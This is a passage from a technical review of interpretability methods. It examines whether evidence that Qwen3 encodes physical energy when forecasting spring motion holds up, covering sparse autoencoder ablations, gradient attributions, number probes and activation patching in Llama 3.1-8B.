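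Removing random features might also have made little difference to Qwen3's forecasts, but random features are too easy a comparison. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero at any given token, so removing them there changes nothing. A search for high correlations favours features that are active often. If a feature is either on or off, its correlation with a quantity spread evenly over a range cannot exceed 0.17 when the feature is on 1% of the time, but can reach 0.87 when it is on half the time. The energy-correlated features are therefore probably more active than average, and removing them takes more out of the residual stream. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) addresses this by pairing each feature it removes with five random ones of similar activation size at the same positions. For Qwen3, an even better control would be the 100 features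 that correlate best with a random number assigned to each trajectory, because that search would also favour steady, active features but would not involve energy.

The autoencoder itself is another source of damage. Let $h$ be the original activation vector, $\hat h$ the autoencoder's reconstruction, and $c_i$ and $d_i$ the value and direction of feature $i$. If the model continues from the reconstruction without the features in a set $S$, the total change to its activations is

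$$-\,(h - \hat h)\; -\sum_{i\in S} c_i d_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is present even if $S$ is empty. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cancels it by comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. Tiwari and colleagues avoid it by subtracting the features from the original activations. Song and colleagues seem to have done neither, since they describe passing the residual stream through the autoencoder and comparing the resulting forecast with the intact model's.

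The reconstruction error can be much larger than the change from removing features. In the Gemma experiment, the reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original, so the error was about 46% of the vector's length. Removing the shared features took away only 5.7%. If Tiwari and colleagues had passed on the reconstruction, the autoencoder would have disturbed the model about eight times as much as the removal they wanted to study. Qwen3's autoencoders may have been more accurate, since Song and colleagues trained them on the activations they were analysing. An additional run with the reconstruction in place and no features removed would have shown how much the reconstruction alone disturbed the model.

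### What an autoencoder feature contains

Even with both controls, the removal would be informative about energy only if the features separate energy from other quantities. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few features merges correlated signals. In its simplest example, the autoencoder has a single feature for two signals, one of which occurs only when the other does. The feature learns mainly the more common signal but mixes in the other at about a quarter of the strength, because this lowers the average reconstruction error. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, the merging was far worse in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536.

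The autoencoders that Song and colleagues used had only twice as many features as coordinates, and physical quantities are highly correlated. A feature that tracks energy could therefore also encode frequency or amplitude, and setting it to zero would remove all of them. However, the autoencoders had to represent only lists of numbers, which probably involve fewer separate signals than ordinary text.

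In some models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have activations far larger than the rest, so a single direction accounts for much of its variation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the features with the largest effects when removed often only help to rebuild this direction, and that these features differ between autoencoders trained from different random starts. Hoang and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders with frozen random parts did about as well as fully trained ones at editing a model's behaviour. A large effect from removing a feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a meaningful unit.

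Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many prompts and compared the changes in output. Removing features connected with operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, mostly had scattered effects that depended on what the model was copying. Forecasting from a list of numbers is also an operation on the prompt, and copying is one way Qwen3 might do it. Removing features that help with copying would then also worsen the forecasts, whether or not those features correlate with energy.

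### From removal to gradients

The revision avoids reconstruction errors by working with the raw residual stream, and it replaces removal with a gradient calculation for each coordinate $h_i$:

$$a_i = \left|\,h_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(x_3)}{\partial h_i}\right|,$$

where $p(x_3)$ is the probability the model gives to the digits of the third displacement. The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability changes when $h_i$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by $h_i$ estimates how much the log-probability would change if someone set the coordinate to zero. The estimate is first-order, meaning that it assumes the same rate applies all the way to zero. Its great advantage is speed, since one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all coordinates.

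Song and colleagues then test whether coordinates that correlate better with a physical quantity also have larger attributions. For each quantity and layer, they

1. rank the coordinates by the absolute value of their correlation with the quantity and divide them into groups;
2. take the median attribution in each group;
3. drop the top tenth of the values, so that a few extreme ones cannot dominate;
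4. fit a Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points.

Suppose four groups remain after the cut, and that the coordinates within each group are alike:

| Correlation with energy | Size of activation | Size of gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

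The six pairs of groups have slopes of −0.010, 0.005, 0.010, 0.013, 0.020 and 0.030. Their median is about 0.012, so coordinates that correlate more strongly with energy tend to contribute more to the prediction.

In valid forecasts, the slopes for energy-related quantities were positive in the middle layers, while those for the displacement and velocity of the third mass were close to zero. In failed forecasts, the slopes were also close to zero. Song and colleagues infer that the model uses energy to make its forecast, whereas its activations only passively reflect displacement.

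### Is energy used and displacement only reflected?

A positive slope is a result about the coordinates that correlate with energy, which can also carry much other information. A coordinate with a correlation of 0.4 shares only 16% of its variance with energy, so its influence on the forecast could come entirely from the other 84%.

The size of the activations is another possible explanation. Every group in the table has the same gradient, so the slope is positive only because the groups with higher correlations also have larger activations. Multiplying an activation by a constant does not change its correlation, but size and correlation could still be related. If all coordinates contain similar amounts of unrelated noise, those that receive stronger signals will be larger and will also correlate better with the quantity the signals track.

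The attribution also includes the constant part of each activation. For example, a coordinate might average 10 and rise and fall by 0.1 with the energy. It can correlate perfectly with energy, but nearly all of its attribution comes from the constant 10, which contains no information about energy. Subtracting each coordinate's average before multiplying by the gradient would remove this part.

The near-zero slopes for displacement and velocity suggest that size is not the whole explanation, since the gradients and activations are the same for every quantity and only the ranking changes. However, a ranking by total energy favours coordinates that stay steady within each trajectory, even when their correlation with energy is accidental, and rankings by kinetic and potential energy partly do the same. Displacement and velocity change more within a trajectory, so their rankings favour different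 coordinates. If steady coordinates influence the output more, perhaps because they hold the frequency or the weights of a recurrence, the slope will be positive for energy but not for displacement. Repeating the calculation with energies swapped between trajectories would test this.

The result for displacement also casts doubt on the method. The vector that Song and colleagues analyse, at the bar before the third displacement, also produces the first digit of $x_3$. By the last layers, it must therefore contain information about the coming displacement that affects the digit probabilities. A measure that finds no special influence for displacement in those layers has missed information the model uses. The model may represent each possible digit in its own direction, in which case no single coordinate would rise steadily with $x_3$. A slope near zero is less surprising in the middle layers,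 where the model may not have computed the displacement yet.

High confidence could explain the flat slopes in failed forecasts. When a model gives its output digit a probability $p$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that digit's score is $1-p$. This is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 when $p = 0.99$, so all attributions shrink together as $p$ approaches 1. A model that keeps repeating almost the same number, as in most of the failed forecasts, may give its digits probabilities close to 1, and its slopes would then be close to zero whatever its activations represent. None of the four steps corrects for this, but dividing each slope by the typical attribution in the same forecast would.

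### How far to trust the gradients

Confidence is one case of saturation, which affects gradient methods generally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output rises by 0.993 as an input goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at 1 is 0.034. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore understates the effect by a factor of about 30.

Researchers have measured such errors in language models by comparing gradient estimates with the results of activation patching. These estimates come from attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between a coordinate's values in two prompts, whereas Song and colleagues multiply it by the coordinate's whole value. Both methods assume that the output changes linearly with the coordinate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components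 with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the component, so examining the component itself does not reveal it.

Song and colleagues apply their method in the residual stream, where gradient estimates are particularly unreliable. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient estimates with true effects on sentences in which a model must work out who received an object. It found the estimates much less reliable in GPT-2 Small's residual stream than in its attention outputs, and cites earlier work that attributes this to the stream's large activations and the normalisation that follows. Normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, so changing one large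 coordinate also rescales all the others. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers, gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects. Modifying the backward pass, partly by treating the normalisation factor as a constant, raised the correlation to 0.956.

In Qwen3's last layer, normalisation has an exact consequence. Multiplying the final vector by any positive constant leaves the output practically unchanged, so for the next digit

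$$\sum_i h_i\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h_i} = 0 .$$

The attributions of all 5,120 coordinates therefore add up to zero before Song and colleagues take absolute values, even though setting all the coordinates to zero would destroy the forecast.

Taking the median over a group of coordinates does not necessarily remove the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. If every estimate were off by the same amount, the slope would not change, but taking absolute values first makes a shared error uneven. In Qwen3-14B, the model in the revision, they measured 256 neurons per layer exactly and used some of these measurements to correct the estimates for the rest. On three language tasks, the remaining error was about 1% of the total effect, and the procedure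 took less than three seconds per layer. A similar check on the spring forecasts should be practical.

The reliability of gradient estimates varies across networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between gradient estimates and patching results in one robot-control model, and concludes that good agreement in one model should not be assumed to hold in another. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers. Gradient size predicted the effect of removing a component fairly well for reversal, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but poorly for sorting, at 0.27. Ye used gradients of the weights, so these figures do not carry over to activations, but the reason for the poor prediction in sorting might. Some components could stand in for one another, so removing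 one lowered sorting accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. If Qwen3 stores displacement in several places, single-coordinate attributions could miss its importance in the same way.

Evidence also supports combining correlation with gradients. Only 2 of the 16 features most aligned with Tiwari and colleagues' probe were among the 16 with the largest gradients, but removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answers most. Combining the two measures is therefore a sensible way to choose candidates for an intervention. The revision identifies candidates but does not include the intervention itself, which Tiwari and colleagues carried out.

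### Why the revision does not steer

To steer a model, a researcher adds a chosen vector to its activations and observes how the output changes. Song and colleagues say they did not try this because the representation of a physical quantity may be spread over many directions in activation space. They cite Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, who found in 2026 that they had to change dozens of these directions together to alter a model's representation of the direction of motion. This is a good reason to expect that steering a single coordinate would fail, but a weaker reason not to steer Qwen3 at all, because Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with language models, where changes along far fewer directions have been enough.

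No experiment in either version sets the represented energy to a new value and checks the forecast against it. For example, the 1 kg mass on its spring has 0.5 joules of energy as it moves outward through the centre at 1 metre per second. Raising the represented energy to 0.72 joules should raise the forecast speed to 1.2 metres per second and the forecast displacement a tenth of a second later by 0.02 m. An interchange test can check this kind of prediction. Log-probabilities can't, because they show only that the original digits have become less likely, not which digits would replace them.

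Gradients could at least come closer to answering the question if a researcher fitted a direction $u$ for energy across all coordinates and calculated how the average predicted displacement $\bar x_3$ changes along it, $\sum_i u_i\,\partial \bar x_3/\partial h_i$. The result would keep the signs that the absolute values discard, and the researcher could compare its sign and size with what mechanics predicts.

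## Probes for numbers, forecasts and uncertainty

The activations in Qwen3 that correlate with energy may also follow other quantities, and the experiments so far cannot establish which. Several studies that were not looking for physical quantities have trained probes on models that read numbers. These probes recover the values of the numbers, the forecast the model is about to write, and the average and spread of a series. Other measurements, which need no training, show how regular a series is. All of these properties are related to displacement, velocity or energy, so a physical finding has to be compared with them.

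### The value of a number

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number because the values covered many orders of magnitude. At every layer, the probes had a high $R^2$, but fewer than half of their estimates came within 1% of the true number.

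Both can be true because the range is wide. If each length is equally common and the numbers of a given length are evenly distributed, a probe that used only the digit count would reach an $R^2$ of 0.99. In LLaMA-2-7B's first layer, the probe seems to have used little besides the digit count, since it gave similar estimates for numbers of the same length.

Probes could still read the first number in the question at every later token. But when Zhu and colleagues patched the tokens that were not part of a number, the answer hardly changed, except at the last token of the prompt, where the model seems to keep its result. They conclude that the model mostly stores the value at the other positions without using it. Adding the probe's answer direction to six middle layers of Mistral-7B increased the printed answer in 73% of cases. This is some evidence that the model uses that direction, though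 an increase of any size counted as a success.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that earlier probes were unsuited to the wave-like patterns in which models store numbers. Some components of a number's vector rise and fall as the number increases, each with its own frequency. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, all of which have one token for each number from 0 to 999, and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight.

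Their probe gives every candidate value $r$ from 0 to 999 a score and picks the highest:

$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_j a_j \sin(f_j r + \phi_j)\,(Wh)_j .$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $W$ is a learned matrix. Training also sets the amplitude $a_j$, frequency $f_j$ and phase $\phi_j$ of each wave. In six models reading ordinary text, such as recipes and medical notes, the probe recovered numbers absent from its training data with over 90% accuracy at most layers. A probe trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary text, but one trained on ordinary text did work on the arithmetic prompts. A bare list of displacements resembles neither, so the probe would need to be tested on such lists separately.

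The models also use this code. When Llama, OLMo or Phi was about to give a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. With the strength of the push tuned for each layer and operation, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

In a wave code, a single coordinate's correlation with a quantity can be misleadingly low or high. A coordinate that repeats every 10 numbers identifies the last digit, but its correlation with the number is below 0.01 over the range from 0 to 999. A coordinate that completes one slow cycle over the whole range, with its low point at 500, has a correlation of 0.96 with the squared distance from 500. If a mass swings between 50 and 950, its potential energy is proportional to that squared distance, and the coordinate's correlation with the energy is 0.97. An activation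 that only helped to encode the printed number could therefore be mistaken for an excellent energy detector. Qwen3 reads one digit at a time and may store whole values differently, but it is easy to check for this mistake by fitting waves of the displacement alongside the energy.

### The forecast before its first digit

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tested whether a model that writes a number digit by digit already has the whole number in its activations at the comma before it, or computes each digit only when it writes it. The paper used Llama-2-7B, which has one token per digit, and joined the activations of the model's last eight layers into one vector of 32,768 values.

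The targets ranged from thousandths to thousands, and an ordinary probe trained on squared error would attend mainly to the largest. Piskorz and colleagues therefore divided the task between two small neural networks. One estimates the order of magnitude, $m = \lfloor \log_{10}|y| \rfloor$, and the other estimates the number divided by $10^m$. For 348 the right answers are 2 and 3.48. The final estimate combines the three most probable orders of magnitude,

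$$\hat y = \sum_{k} p_k\, r_k\, 10^{k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of order $k$ and $r_k$ the scaled value for that order. They call this a magnitude-factorised probe. Compared with a single network of the same width, it cut the mean squared error by between a third and two fifths.

The training series came from seven functions: a plain sine, a sine on a rising line, a sine that grows away from the centre, the product of two sines, two kinds of wave packet, and random numbers. Piskorz and colleagues added noise, shifted and stretched the series to four scales, and cut out pieces of 3 to 40 readings. They did not rescale the numbers in the prompt, so the amplitude remained visible. They drew 100 continuations of each piece from the model, then trained one probe to predict the mean of these samples and another to predict the median. A third probe predicted the greedy output, the number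 the model writes when it always takes the most probable digit.

The probes found the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. For series between −1 and 1, their mean squared error was 0.006 for the mean and median (a typical miss of about 0.08) and 0.015 for the greedy output. Estimating the greedy output from the average of the series gave an error of 0.065, and using the last value gave 0.109. The activations therefore contain much more than the rough size of the first digit, but the probes do not recover every digit the model will print. Results were similar in four other models, including Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

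For uncertainty, a second set of probes estimated seven quantiles of the model's samples. To fit the quantile at level $\tau$, training minimised

$$\max\big(\tau\,(y-\hat q),\;(1-\tau)(\hat q-y)\big)$$

over the samples $y$. At $\tau = 0.95$, a sample above the estimate $\hat q$ costs 19 times as much as one equally far below it, so the best estimate has 95% of the samples beneath it. The resulting 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of Llama-2's samples, depending on the scale of the series.

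These figures may overstate how well the probe works. Piskorz and colleagues cut 120 pieces from each series, so the 33,600 pieces at each scale came from only 280 series, and they assigned the pieces to training and test sets at random. Nearly every test piece would then come from the same series as some training pieces. On about 45,000 sequences from 31 collections of real data, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples with a random split, but only 82.1% when the test collections were absent from training and 67.7% when the probe had trained only on the artificial series. A probe trained on 10 to 20 readings was slightly less well calibrated on shorter and longer prompts. Contexts of several hundred steps, like those for the spring chains, are far longer than any tested here.

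The probe has a hidden layer and roughly 17 million weights in each of its two networks, so it could perhaps take the recent readings from the activations and work out a forecast itself. Training the same probe on the raw readings would show how well it can forecast on its own, but Piskorz and colleagues do not report such a test, nor did they intervene on the activations. One result supports their view that the probe reads the model's own forecast. Among probes that used a single layer, the mean was easiest to recover from layer 30 of 32, where the model should have nearly finished that forecast.

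If both findings hold for a list of displacements, velocity is easy to decode. The next first difference is the forecast minus the current reading, and a linear probe can do this subtraction if both values are linearly encoded, even when the model has never computed the difference. Evidence that a model itself uses first differences therefore has to come from interventions.

### Curves for the mean and the spread

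In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied series with no dynamics. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution.

They then varied the mean from 300 to 700 at a fixed standard deviation and recorded the activations at the commas. These activations lay along a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 at a fixed mean produced a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. The high accuracy in the first layer suggests that part of the computation is simple, since attention that just averages the vectors of earlier numbers would produce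 an activation that depends on the mean.

Because the curve bends, no single direction represents the mean over the whole range. A probe that separates 300 from 350 still works on nearby pairs of means but becomes less accurate on pairs farther along the curve. Researchers looking for a single "energy direction" could have the same problem.

In another experiment, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean followed quickly, while its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 numbers to settle. A statistician who assumed the distribution never changes would adapt far more slowly, estimating a mean of only 392 after 300 of the new numbers. When the mean kept switching back and forth, the model adapted faster with each switch.

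Sarfati and colleagues also steered the model from a mean of 300 to one of 500. They averaged the activations for means of 300 and 700, then moved the last layer's activations along the straight line from the first average towards the second. The predicted mean reached 500, but the predicted spread became much too wide. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. Steering with probe directions gave similar results, but following the curve of probes preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

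The failure of the straight line is a little surprising. Apart from the final normalisation, the halfway point in the last layer averages the log-probabilities of the two ends. For two normal distributions of equal spread, this average gives a normal distribution with the same spread, centred between them. The widening must therefore come from the normalisation or from differences between the model's distributions and true normal ones, most likely in the tails, where the two ends overlap. For the springs, raising a represented energy along a straight line may change more than the energy, so a researcher would need to check that the forecast still looks like a vibration.

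A probe for energy could instead be detecting the model's representation of spread. Over whole swings, the variance of a mass's displacement is half the squared amplitude, and its energy is the spring's stiffness times that variance. If amplitudes vary evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 m, and stiffnesses vary evenly and independently between 1 and 2 newtons per metre, amplitude alone has a correlation of 0.92 with energy. For a single spring, rescaling every series to the same range removes most of the link between spread and energy. In a free chain, the spread would still differ between trajectories, because drift and the second vibration change how the readings are distributed over the range.

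### Regular and irregular series

A model's activations also differ between regular and chaotic inputs. In their 2026 graph study, Bao and colleagues treated the tokens of a prompt as points in a network, and joined each pair with a strength $W_{ij}$ equal to the attention between them, averaged over heads and over both directions. If $X_i$ is the activation vector of token $i$, the roughness of the activations over this network is

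$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\lVert X_i - X_j\rVert^2 ,$$

which is small when tokens joined by strong attention have similar activations. Any set of activations can be written as a sum of standard patterns over the network, ordered from smooth to jagged. From these Bao and colleagues took three measures:

- connectivity, which is low when the network nearly falls apart into separate clusters (its technical name is the normalised Fiedler value);
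- the share of the squared activations that belongs to the more jagged half of the patterns;
- the effective number of patterns, $\exp(-\sum_m p_m\log p_m)$, where $p_m$ is the share of pattern $m$.

They call the squared activations "energy", which has nothing to do with the energy of a physical system.

The inputs were constant series, the logistic map at settings where it repeats every 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps, the same map at two chaotic settings, and one coordinate of the chaotic Lorenz equations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the chaotic series ended up with the lowest connectivity, the largest jagged share and the most patterns. On the last two measures, the repeating series were also ordered roughly by period. This ordering became clearer as the prompt grew, even though several of the simpler series had nearly equal forecast errors. Shuffling the readings removed much of the separation.

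The model may simply be detecting repetition. Connectivity for the series that repeat every 32 and 64 steps at first fell, as it did for the chaotic ones, then began to rise after 150 and 200 readings. In the network for period 64, a tight cluster covered about the first 128 tokens, which hold 64 readings and their commas, or one full period. After that, each reading repeats an earlier one that attention can find. A model that copies would need attention heads that look up earlier occurrences, and such heads should produce this pattern. Bao and colleagues skipped single layers as a first causal test. Skipping layers 14 and 15 harmed chaotic forecasts more than periodic ones, but skipping a layer removes everything it does, so this test cannot show that the network's structure matters.

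Irregularity could be related to energy in the free chain. For given masses and springs, the masses pass through each other more often when the chain has more energy, and each crossing interrupts the regular motion. An activation that tracked the irregularity of the series so far would stay fairly steady within a trajectory and could correlate with total energy across trajectories. Bao and colleagues did not test coupled springs, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

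### A comparison that could single out energy

A study of random letters shows how to separate a hidden quantity from the forecast that depends on it. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models long sequences from hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between a few unseen states and print a letter at each step. An ideal reader keeps track of the probability of each unseen state given the letters so far. This list of probabilities is the belief state $\eta$, and the probabilities of the next letter follow from it as

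$$p = \eta M,$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix for each process.

Linear probes recovered the belief state $\eta$ with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random belief states gave very low scores. These scores alone don't show that the model represents more than $p$, because any model that predicts well must have something close to $p$ in its activations, and a probe can often estimate $\eta$ from that. Balcells and colleagues therefore also estimated $\eta$ from the true $p$, without using the model. In two of the four families of processes, the activations gave better estimates than $p$. In the third, the result varied from process to process. In the fourth, the activations had no advantage because $\eta$ can be calculated exactly from $p$.

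This is convincing because the size of the advantage mostly tracked how large theory allowed it to be, with correlations between 0.85 and 1.00 across most models and families. Installing a different belief state over the last ten tokens also moved the predictions towards the letters that state implied, while installing a random one did not. Since a new belief state usually changes $p$ as well, Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the part of the belief state beyond $p$ affects later predictions. They also chose processes that the models predict well.

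For the springs, the place of $p$ would go to a list $z$ of everything generic that the model may encode. It should include waves and squares of the recent displacements, the model's forecast with its quantiles, the mean and spread of the series so far, the weights of a fitted recurrence and a measure of irregularity. With $h$ for the activations and $Q$ for the physical quantity, the comparison is

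$$\Delta R^2 = R^2(Q \text{ from } h) - R^2(Q \text{ from } z),$$

with both scores taken on new trajectories. The systems should be chosen so that $z$ leaves much of $Q$ unexplained.

Because positions do not fix the overall scale of the energy, the prompt would have to state the mass in words. The 1 kg and 10 kg masses compared earlier, on springs of 4 and 40 newtons per metre, would serve, since they move identically but differ tenfold in energy. The model would of course also encode the stated mass, and a linear probe could add a contribution from the mass to one from the motion without the model ever multiplying them. For four equally common prompts with unscaled displacements, the best such sum gives:

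| Mass (kg) | Released from (m) | Energy (J) | Best sum of separate contributions (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 |

These estimates are poor, and one is negative, yet their $R^2$ is 0.81. The probe would need to score clearly higher than this, on combinations of mass and motion absent from its training, to suggest that the model combines the two into an energy. An untrained network should also serve as a baseline, since a large activation vector may contain products of its inputs by chance.

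The task would also have to change, because computing the energies doesn't help a model that only has to continue the positions. The task would have to include a question that depends on the energy, such as how far the mass would compress a second spring if it broke loose at the centre and hit that spring.

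## Patching first differences in Llama 3.1-8B

The best causal evidence that a text-trained model uses something like velocity comes from an experiment on lists of numbers, with no physics involved. Chowdhury and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of whole numbers in which the differences between consecutive numbers repeat but the numbers do not. They then copied activations from one list into another and checked whether this also transferred a difference. In a list of displacements, such a difference is the velocity multiplied by the time step.

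### Repeating steps without repeating numbers

A short list of this kind is

52, 55, 48, 53, 70, 73, 66, …

The first three steps are 3, −7 and 5. After a jump of 17, the steps 3 and −7 repeat, so the next step should be 5 and the next number 71. A model cannot find this answer by copying an earlier number, because 71 has not appeared before.

Each list begins with 16 numbers joined by 15 different steps, all between −9 and 9 and never zero. The list then jumps to a new value and repeats the same steps in order. The model reads 29 numbers and forecasts the thirtieth. In one example, the first half begins 403, 405, 400 and the second begins 436, 438, 433. The last number the model reads is 450, which follows a step of 6. In the first half, the step of 6 goes from 411 to 417, and the next step is −8, to 409, so the correct forecast is 450 − 8 = 442. Each of these numbers is one token in Llama,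 and commas separate them. The 409 is token 27, the 450 is token 57, and the model makes its forecast at the comma after the 450, token 58.

Over 10,000 lists, the forecasts had a mean absolute error of 4.27 and an $R^2$ of 0.9958. Chowdhury and colleagues call this strong performance, but repeating the last number would give a mean error of about 5, since steps of every size from 1 to 9 are equally likely. The $R^2$ is high because the steps are small compared with the range of the numbers, which is 0 to 999. If the numbers are evenly spread over that range, repeating the last one would give an $R^2$ of 0.9996, higher than the model's.

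A fairer score would be the $R^2$ on the steps, where repeating the last number scores zero. The steps have a variance of 31.7. The square of the model's mean absolute error is 18.3, and its mean squared error must be at least that large, so its $R^2$ on the steps is at most $1 - 18.3/31.7 \approx 0.42$.

These averages don't show how many lists the model solves. It could be exactly right on 60% of them and miss the others by about 11, or it could almost never be exactly right. Chowdhury and colleagues don't report the share of exact answers, and they ran their interventions on 100 lists that the model had solved exactly. Picking one of the 18 possible steps at random would solve about 556 of the 10,000 lists, so finding 100 solved lists isn't evidence of skill. The interventions can show how the model solves a list when it succeeds, but not how often it works that way.

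### Induction over differences

The proposed mechanism is a variant of the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers of small transformers work together. The first copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The second uses this information to find a token whose predecessor matches the current token and copies that token, so after "A B … A" the pair predicts B.

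Olsson and colleagues have strong causal evidence for this in small models without feed-forward layers, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones. They also suggest that the match can be approximate, which would let the same circuit handle more abstract patterns.

To continue a list of repeating steps, the model would have to

1. subtract neighbouring numbers and store each step at the number it leads to;
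2. find the earlier place where the latest step, 6, also occurred, and attend to the number after it, 409;
3. retrieve the step stored there, −8, and not the number itself;
4. add −8 to 450.

An ordinary induction head, or context parroting, would return 409. Chowdhury and colleagues call their mechanism concept induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term for heads that copy whole words, where ordinary induction heads copy single tokens. The copied words are already in the prompt, but the model has to compute the −8.

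Each number in the second half of a list also equals the corresponding number in the first half plus a constant, 33 in the example, so a model could reach 442 by adding 33 to 409. The patching experiment helps to distinguish the two methods.

### Probes for the step and the last number

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained linear probes on 4,500 lists and tested them on 500 others. One probe decoded the step from the 4,096 activations at token 27, and another decoded the last number from those at token 57. The step became decodable after about layer 7, with an $R^2$ above 0.8, and stayed decodable through the first 16 layers, though accuracy declined slightly. The last number was easiest to decode in the early layers and gradually became harder to decode after layer 8.

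As a control, Chowdhury and colleagues used probes to try to read each quantity from the other token. Both probes did badly, and the one for the step had a negative $R^2$. They conclude that the model stores each quantity at a particular place.

The number of training lists makes this conclusion doubtful. With almost as many weights as examples, a least-squares probe fits a great deal of noise. If the activations are roughly normally distributed, its error on new lists exceeds the smallest possible linear error by a factor of about

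$$\frac{n-1}{n-p-1} = \frac{4499}{403} \approx 11,$$

where $n$ is the number of training lists and $p$ the number of activations. An $R^2$ of 0.8 at token 27 therefore suggests that the best linear probe would reach about 0.98, so the main result is stronger than it looks. But a control probe would score below zero unless the best linear probe could explain more than 91% of the variance. Token 57 could contain a good deal of information about the earlier step and still fail this test. Training on more lists, which are easy to generate, would settle the matter.

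It is also unclear which control the published curves show. The text describes probes at the wrong token, but the figure's caption describes shuffled labels. The poor result for the last number fits shuffled labels better. In the example, the numbers at tokens 27 and 57 differ by only 41. If such gaps are typical, a probe that could read the first number should estimate the second quite well.

### Moving a step into a list of 100s

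The second list used for patching was 29 copies of the number 100. Without patching, the model should predict another 100. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced one token's vector in this list with the vector from the original list, at every layer from a chosen layer to the top of the model.

They also replaced the final token's queries with those from the original list, starting one layer higher. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each token's value to bring in. The replacement queries direct attention to the place where the model found the step in the original list. If the vector at token 27 supplies −8 and later layers add it to the last number, the model should now predict 92.

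The probability of 100 plus the step rose sharply when the replacement was at token 27 and started at layer 14 or later. This is strong causal evidence because the output moved towards a value that the hypothesis had specified. It also counts against the idea that the model copies 409 and adds a fixed 33, because that would not give 92. However, patching a whole vector cannot rule out that the vector at token 27 contains both 409 and 417 and that a later layer subtracts them. A probe could also do the subtraction itself, but to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8 it would have to read each number to within about 2.

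Layer 14 is not necessarily where the model first computes or retrieves the step. A replacement that starts at layer 5 includes everything in one that starts at layer 14, so a missing step cannot be the reason it fails. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that replacements starting at earlier layers disrupt the computation by mixing the two runs.

The experiment tests retrieval and addition but not the search for the matching step, because the replaced queries already specify where to attend. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that restoring activations in a corrupted run, as this experiment does, shows that they are sufficient for a behaviour, not that they are necessary. The guide also recommends trying several corrupted prompts and using log-probabilities or differences between output scores, because plain probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Chowdhury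 and colleagues used one corrupted list and plain probabilities. They report the change only for the expected answer, so it is unclear whether other numbers near 100 also became more probable.

Combining activations from such different lists could also make the model behave in ways it normally would not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways that produce the expected answer in a way the model normally does not.

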